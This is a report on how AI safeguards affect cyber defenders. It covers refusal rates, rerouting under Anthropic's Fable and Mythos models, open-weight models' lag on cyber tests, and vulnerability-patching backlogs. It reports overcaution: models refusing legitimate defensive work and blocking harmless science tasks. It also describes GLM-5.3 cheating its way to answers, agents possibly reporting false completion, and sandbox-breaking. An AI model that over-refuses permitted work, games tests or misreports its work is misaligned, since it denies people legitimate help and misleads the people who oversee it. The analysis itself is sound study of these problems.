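The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 43.8% of these requests, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 18.9% of those for incident response, but none for log analysis. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, against 11.2% of the rest. When students said they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of requests, against 11.6% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that such a claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that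 models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign because attackers make it too.

The researchers used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any one of a set of phrases, including warnings that something might be malicious or open to misuse. A complete and helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain such a warning, so the program may have overcounted refusals, especially in malware analysis.

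Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 replies themselves. The program had marked 50% of these replies as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, agreeing with the program on 80% of the replies. This means they confirmed 65 of the program's 100 refusals and found another 5 among the 100 replies it had not marked. The paper describes the sample as random, but the program marked only 12.2% of all replies as refusals, so a random 200 should have contained about 24. Perhaps the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of each kind.

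If they did, it is possible to correct the published rates by assuming that the program made the same errors throughout.

| Requests | Refusal rate in the paper | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 12% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% | 17% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% | 11% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% | 9% |
| For system hardening | 43.8% | 31% |
| For malware analysis | 34.3% | 26% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 23% |
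| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% | 12% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 18% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% | 12% |

Correcting for the program's errors barely changes the overall refusal rate, because the program missed about as many refusals as it wrongly counted. The correction does shrink the differences between groups, and attack vocabulary doubles the refusal rate instead of nearly tripling it. The correction is rough, since it depends on five missed refusals and the program's errors probably varied by subject.

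Some of the most striking results also come from very few requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary, and that these accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. About seven in eight refusals were therefore for requests without it. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50%, is for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, and represents about five refusals out of ten requests. For individual tasks the text gives percentages without counts, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

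Another of the researchers' tests suggests that refusals depend more on the subject of a request than on its wording. They trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. One given a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.83. Developers could fix a crude list of forbidden words fairly easily, but a model that reacts to anything resembling an attack is harder to fix, because much defensive work resembles one.

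The study does not show that refusals harmed the students' defence. Its methods section describes a plan to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result from that analysis. Each record contains one request and one reply, so the data do not show whether the student asked again, tried another model or did the job by hand. The study also did not measure how often the same safeguards stopped attackers. Some refusals may have been reasonable. At least one request was for an offensive tool to train competitors with, which is legitimate in a competition but might well be something a provider would deny to a stranger.

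The results are also old by the standards of the field. Alex Levinson, a co-author and the competition's executive director, has noticed tighter restrictions in more recent competitions, but the team has not had a chance to repeat the count.

### Rerouting and false positives in 2026

Refusals have become harder to count since then, because a safeguard may now pass a request to a weaker model instead of rejecting it. Anthropic introduced this arrangement for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

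The 5% is the share of all sessions with any rerouting, whether justified or not, and it covers other subjects such as biology. Some people have misread it as a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. The cybersecurity classifier is deliberately broad and covers offensive tasks in general as well as exploit development (The Hacker News, 2026). Most sessions probably have nothing to do with security. If one in 50 sessions involved security, the safeguards could reroute all of those and still affect only 2% of the total.

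Security professionals reported a much higher rate in their own work. A practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief UK found that legitimate security prompts were rerouted significantly more than 5% of the time, and that ordinary terms such as CVE, the standard label for a published vulnerability, frequently triggered the rerouting. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of X-Force Offensive Research, complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. These accounts make it hard to believe that the safeguards rarely affected defenders, but they can't establish a rate, because people who had no trouble were less likely to post about it.

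Some of these blocks were intentional. Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups, which SecurityBrief UK lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5 blocked the first two. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, which Anthropic acknowledges are "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals". The company expected to block these activities until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be trustworthy.

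Developers' false-positive figures can leave out blocked defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends its safeguards to block penetration testers, even authorised ones, so these blocks do not count as false positives and would continue even if the false-positive rate fell to zero.

In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It continued to block such searches in compiled binaries, which are programs translated into machine code, reasoning that attackers are more likely to work without the source. To measure mistaken blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how often each newer model's safeguards blocked them. Fable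 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5, which has weaker cyber abilities. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because its cyber abilities are stronger.

This is a much better measure than the share of all sessions because it covers only defensive work. However, the result depends on which work the language model classified as defensive. The sample also covers only people who were already using Claude for security, so it leaves out anyone who had given up on Claude after too many refusals.

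Later figures suggest rapid improvement. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the September launch, says Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cyber safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early testing. The two reductions don't measure quite the same thing, because the September figure covers false positives and the November figure covers all cyber blocks. If they did, 100 mistaken blocks in June would have become 16 by November. Neither figure shows how often defenders are still blocked.

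Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, most of the blocks removed in Fable 5.2 were probably mistakes. Pogorelec notes that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

A block rate, like a refusal rate, does not show how much work defenders lose, and Opus 4.8 may do a task rerouted to it just as well. Researchers would learn more by giving the same tasks to two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards.

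Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Since the two have the same knowledge and skill, any difference in their results beyond chance must come from the safeguards. If Fable were compared with another company's more permissive model, a difference in ability could also explain the results. Test scores also measure finished work, so they include what the fallback model contributes.

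Most of the published scores that would allow this comparison are unrelated to security. The table combines the September results that paddo reports with those on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

| Test | General-release version | Version with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, technical and scientific computing | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific research | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% |
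| CVE Rediscovery, finding published vulnerabilities | No score listed | Mythos 5.2: 89.6% |
| CyScenarioBench, cybersecurity, Anthropic's tasks | No score listed | Mythos 5.2: 76.3% |
| CyScenarioBench, cybersecurity, OpenAI's tasks | No score listed | GPT-6 Cyber: 61% |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. The 5.1-point gap equals three or four tasks. Anthropic attributes it to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened, and paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. The safeguards thus impeded work they were never meant to affect. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would still appear in roughly 7% of comparisons.

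The gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is only 0.7 points. That may be because the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are more precise, or because the tasks in this test look less like hacking. Scores for both 5.2 versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would help show which explanation is right.

In the cybersecurity rows, Anthropic lists only Mythos. According to the system card for the previous version, Fable had no cyber scores then because the classifiers fired across every cyber capability test, which made Fable 5.1 perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with rerouting switched off at the June launch, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on offensive tasks.

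That is a good result for a safeguard against attackers, but the cyber tests in the system card all involve writing exploits, so they don't measure how much the safeguards interfere with fixing code or investigating a break-in. CVE Rediscovery is closer to defensive work, since it measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. If Fable 5.2 scored close to 89.6%, its safeguards would hinder defenders very little in finding vulnerabilities. If it scored no better than Opus 4.8, defenders would lose the whole difference between the two models. The closest published substitute is Opus 5.5's score of 81.3% without safeguards, but Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that answers Fable's blocked requests.

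How much defenders lose by using a weaker model depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's September tests, models searched open-source programs for a new vulnerability and then tried to exploit it, with all safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 at least found a way to crash the program in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. But Mythos reached the highest level of exploitation 17 times, and Opus 5 only 4 times. At the time, Anthropic was recommending Opus 5 to vetted users whose security work Fable blocked. This result suggests those users could find flaws about as often as they would have with Mythos, but were much less able to demonstrate how serious the flaws were.

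The effect of OpenAI's safeguards is even harder to estimate from these figures, because Anthropic's page gives a score of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber but none for OpenAI's standard version. Each company also used its own tasks for CyScenarioBench, so the difference between 61% and 76.3% is not evidence about their safeguards. Even a score for the standard version might not isolate the safeguards' effect. OpenAI gave the earlier GPT‑5.5‑Cyber additional training to make it more permissive, and such training could change other abilities too. A cleaner test would compare OpenAI's default model with the same model at the vetted level, where the filters refuse less.

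None of these published pairs covers most defenders' everyday work, such as fixing known flaws, sorting alerts, reverse-engineering malware or reconstructing intrusions. An experiment could give these jobs to Fable, Mythos and the fallback model and record whether each succeeded and how long it took.

The share of work defenders lose might differ greatly from the block rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Mythos completes 90% of a set of defensive tasks and the fallback model completes 70%. If the safeguards reroute 30% of the tasks to the fallback model, and these are no harder than the others, Fable completes 84%, or about 7% fewer tasks than Mythos. If the safeguards refuse those tasks outright, as a commercial assistant did when Hugging Face asked for help, Fable completes 63%, or 30% fewer than Mythos.

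In Majumdar and Chavan's model of the race between attackers and defenders, a 7% loss of defenders' discovery raises a 20% probability of compromise to about 23%, and a 30% loss raises it to about 33%. Both figures assume that all of the defenders' discovery depends on the guarded model and that nobody finishes the lost work another way.

According to Anthropic, customers who connect their own software to Claude have to configure rerouting themselves. Without it, an automated defensive agent might get no answer to a blocked request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that agents are especially vulnerable to refusals, because a person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. The Scale AI researchers did not test any agents, so this is a prediction. A comparison of Fable and Mythos on long defensive tasks could test it.

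### Refusals as clues

A refusal may occasionally be useful to a defender. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, describes what it calls "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", the idea that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can also alert defenders to problems they can act on. If a model refuses to go on examining some code, the refusal may suggest that the code contains a flaw.

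This claim comes from CrowdStrike, which sells security products. A block's usefulness as a clue depends on how often safeguards also block sound code. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a safeguard blocks 8 of those and 5% of the others. It would block about 58 files, and about one in seven of them would have a serious flaw, compared with one in 100 for files picked at random. The blocks could therefore help a team decide where to look first. The team would still need another tool or a human expert to find and fix the flaw, and an attacker using the same guarded model would get the same clue.

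## How unrestricted models compare with guarded ones in cyber tests

Refusals put defenders at a disadvantage only if attackers can get an unrestricted model that is about as good as the guarded one. Most public evidence on this comes from tests of open-weight models. In the second half of 2026, the best of these models performed roughly as well as the leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. They were closest to the leaders at finding flaws and much further behind at turning flaws into working exploits.

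A downloaded model may still refuse some requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. However, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 is therefore close to unrestricted for much of the work an attacker needs, even before anyone retrains it.

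### How many months behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and vulnerability research. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

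AISI also placed the models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this range as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long task.

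Other estimates are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by Lyptus Research, put the earlier GLM-5 model 5.7 months behind, according to a summary of the study. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many cyber tests, to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Test | Estimated lag |
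|---|---|---|
| Several from January to September 2025 | Internal tests by AISI | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5 | Task lengths in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks, AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks, AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges, AISI | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score, CAISI | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index, Barry | 6–7 months |

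The eight-month lag sometimes quoted for DeepSeek V4 Pro also comes from CAISI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* shows that the figure describes the model's overall ability rather than its cyber skills.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the longest cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability were doubling in length every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measured a task's length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate of doubling, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind about 36%. Newer models have since improved faster than projected, so each month of lag may now matter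 more.

An attacker may be able to make up some of the difference with a larger budget. When the Lyptus researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget for the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a bigger change than the estimated lag. The test doesn't show whether open-weight models would gain as much.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

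In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests models on writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and gives points for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. These scores make K3 look closer to the leaders than it was, because it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. A partial exploit might save an expert some work, but it is of little use to someone who needs a finished one.

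The security research firm Irregular saw the same pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero, and closed models first completed a scenario in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which involves open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks open-weight models now lack reliability over long tasks more than they lack security knowledge.

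Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). That result is weak evidence of greater ability, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. If Z.ai tested the public version of Fable 5, that model's safeguards may also have lowered its score.

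Other evaluators still found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also broke instructions in separate tests, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached an answer as well as whether the answer is right.

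Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), which covers Anthropic's assessment, describes the two models as close. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in publicising a rival's weak safeguards, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

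Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if GLM-5.3 nearly matches it, GLM-5.3 would be between four and five months behind, less than Barry's estimate of six to seven. The two estimates may be compatible, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump that the most recent models a slightly weaker model can match are the closed models of early 2026, which were already six months old in August.

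Closed models have kept improving since. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% in June, and Mythos 5.2 completed 76.3% in November, though Anthropic may have changed the tasks in between.

On 24 October, Moonshot announced its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The model's general skills are close to the best. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the technical computing test on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of measuring and cutting the model's exploit-writing skill unusually frank, and notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures before it released the weights.

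Even if the cut worked as Moonshot describes, someone with the weights might be able to train the skill back in. Independent testers could measure how much effort that takes. Everyone who downloaded the earlier Kimi K3 also still has it.

### The gap for a defender without vetted access

CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their maximum capability. This is the right comparison for vetted defenders, who can apply for Mythos 5.2 and would be well ahead of anyone using GLM-5.3. Most people get a guarded model instead. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. In CAISI's July report, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

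If GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview, someone who downloads it can probably write better exploits than a defender with ordinary access to Fable. This is the strongest support in the test results for the view that safeguards handicap defenders. The advantage applies only to work that the safeguards block, and a defender with the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.3 could download it too.

### Finding, exploiting and repairing

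A single score for "cyber ability" hides differences between skills. A model that is good at finding bugs in a large codebase may be poor at using one to take control of a program with other defences, or at fixing it without breaking anything users depend on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found little difference between the two models, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

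The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities on record for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after these organisations got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

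The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

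Open-weight models show a similar split. In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's scores for the same model a few weeks later look very different:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 as a share of Mythos Preview |
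|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: writing exploits for known flaws | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% | 37% |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% | 84% |
| PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 52% |

SWE-Bench Verified is the closest of these benchmarks to repair work, but it probably overstates GLM-5.2's ability. It covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and it is public, so models may have seen the answers in training. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a security patch works without breaking anything else.

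If open-weight models find flaws about as well as closed ones, a filter that stops people from searching code does little to limit attackers and hinders maintainers. A filter on exploit writing limits attackers more, at least until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's decision in September to let all users search source code while still blocking exploit development fits these results well.

### What an attempt costs

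Cheaper models let attackers and defenders make more attempts for the same money. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

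The short-task figures cover only tasks that the models never failed, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts. The range figures give the cost per attempt, successful or not. If a $46 run succeeded one time in ten, each success would cost $460 on average. V4-Pro's runs are very cheap, but they usually stall earlier. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised ones.

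Two published figures for the cost of building an exploit with versions of GLM-5.3 differ about fifty-fold, so neither can serve as a typical price. According to a September 2026 summary by Le Fil IA, an automated French news service, Anthropic says the lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure covers a single success and doesn't show the average cost. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts GLM-5.3's cost at roughly $1,000 for each working exploit of Firefox. The model started from security fixes that were already public, so this figure excludes the cost of finding the flaw.

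Anthropic's restricted-access scheme gives only a rough upper limit on the cost of finding a flaw. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with up to $100 million in credits, or at most $10,000 each if they spent nothing else. The true cost could be far lower, but this estimate excludes the labour of checking reports. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour, and that one report in five is real, as at curl. Each real flaw then costs $1,000 in checking before anyone writes a patch. Attackers can save some of this labour, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

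None of these evaluators priced a finished repair, which would have to include testing and installation. Their prices are also based on someone else owning the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. An attacker can avoid buying the chips by renting the model from a host, but the host may then be able to monitor the attacker or cut off access.

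### Attack and defence in the same contest

Almost all of these tests score only attack. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored both attack and defence in *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), which reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's identical machine, with 15 minutes to do it. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

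Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one vulnerability and 13 (28.3%) broke into the other machine. Defence was clearly ahead on this measure. But only 11 teams (23.9%) patched something and kept their services fully available, and only 7 (15.2%) did both and kept the intruder out. Neither of these rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

Balassone and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but the sample is too small to show that attack and defence were equally successful. With 46 teams, the results for attack and for defence that kept services running are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The conditions were also unequal, because defenders had full control of their own machine while attackers started with only an address.

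The strictest measure is also easy to misread, because its 15.2% figure far understates how often defenders stayed safe. A team that patched nothing counts as a failure even if nobody broke in, and attackers failed to break in 33 times out of 46, mostly because the attacking agents were not very good.

The result for repair is more useful. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost some availability, either because of the patch or for other reasons. In a hospital, an agent that fixes a vulnerability but takes down the service can cause another emergency. Since both sides used the same model, the study can't show what happens when only the attacker's model is unrestricted. Repeating the matches with GLM-5.3 on one side and Fable 5.2 on the other would test that directly.

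### Networks that fight back

Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. The Last Ones, a simulated network, has no human defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers built in a route to the end, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether even Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

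Active defence might widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model completed it in seven of ten. If nobody interferes and each attempt is independent, K3 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, while the closed model is almost certain to succeed. If the first failure alerts a security team that ends the attack, K3's chance falls to 10% and the closed model's to 70%. A lag of several months could therefore protect an organisation that watches its network closely but do very little for one that doesn't.

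Other features of the tests make attackers look weaker than they are. The models work alone in the tests, but in a real attack a skilled person could step in when one gets stuck. Attackers can also choose among thousands of organisations and skip the difficult ones, while a model in a cyber range has to attack the network it is given.

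## What records show about the time to find, patch and exploit flaws

Records of real vulnerabilities show how far the abilities seen in controlled tests of AI models have changed the work of people who fix software and people who attack it. By November 2026, AI had made finding flaws much faster, but checking and fixing them lagged well behind. Attackers were exploiting some flaws sooner after publication, though the records don't show the surge in attacks that many people had feared.

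### Finding flaws and fixing them

The most detailed public count covers Anthropic's search of open-source software with Claude models, which runs alongside Project Glasswing. The table draws on three sources: figures for 22 May preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists; a September tally in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026); and Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November.

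| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between May and November, the models found about 640 suspected vulnerabilities a week. Each week, maintainers received about 150 reports and patched about 23 flaws. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

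Many of those reports are recent, which makes the patching rate look worse than it is. It is fairer to count only the 1,596 flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have patched 39% of them in more than five months. Some of the rest may be false alarms or bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but the lag is too large to be explained only by how recent the reports are.

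Outsiders dispute the number of patches. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the early data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number listed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That is probably too low, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Part of the difference may be because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends.

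The largest backlog is of suspected flaws not yet reported to maintainers. By November, about 28,400 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, or three-quarters, had received no outside review and had not gone to a maintainer. Six security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those reviewed had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners know of many real flaws that they lack the capacity to report.

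Fixes have kept up with discoveries better where the organisation that finds the flaws also owns the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

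Companies in Glasswing also found the most flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and there is no matching count of patches, so it doesn't show whether patching kept up with discovery.

### The load on maintainers

Anthropic has reduced its queue partly by sending more reports to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first. By November, it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports this way, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck argues that this shifts the work of validation to maintainers.

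Much of that work can be wasted. Maintainers of the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. They accepted 24% of the reports they had assessed, whereas the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the project doesn't consider it a security problem, but maintainers still have to read and answer those reports. Projects audited less heavily than curl may receive a higher share of useful reports.

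Inflated severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. So the maintainers gave a lower severity rating to at least 44% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical.

CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report vulnerabilities, to backlogs of reports. The programmes were curl's and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Automated repair helps less than it could because someone has to review the patches too. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

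### How often a find deprives an attacker

Fixing a flaw sets attackers back only if they already know about it or would have found it. How often different people independently find the same flaw roughly indicates how often that is the case.

Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in that time. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software and put the rate at 15–20%. RAND measured how often outsiders found flaws that their holders had kept secret, while *Taking Stock* counted duplicate reports to software makers, often from researchers examining the same products.

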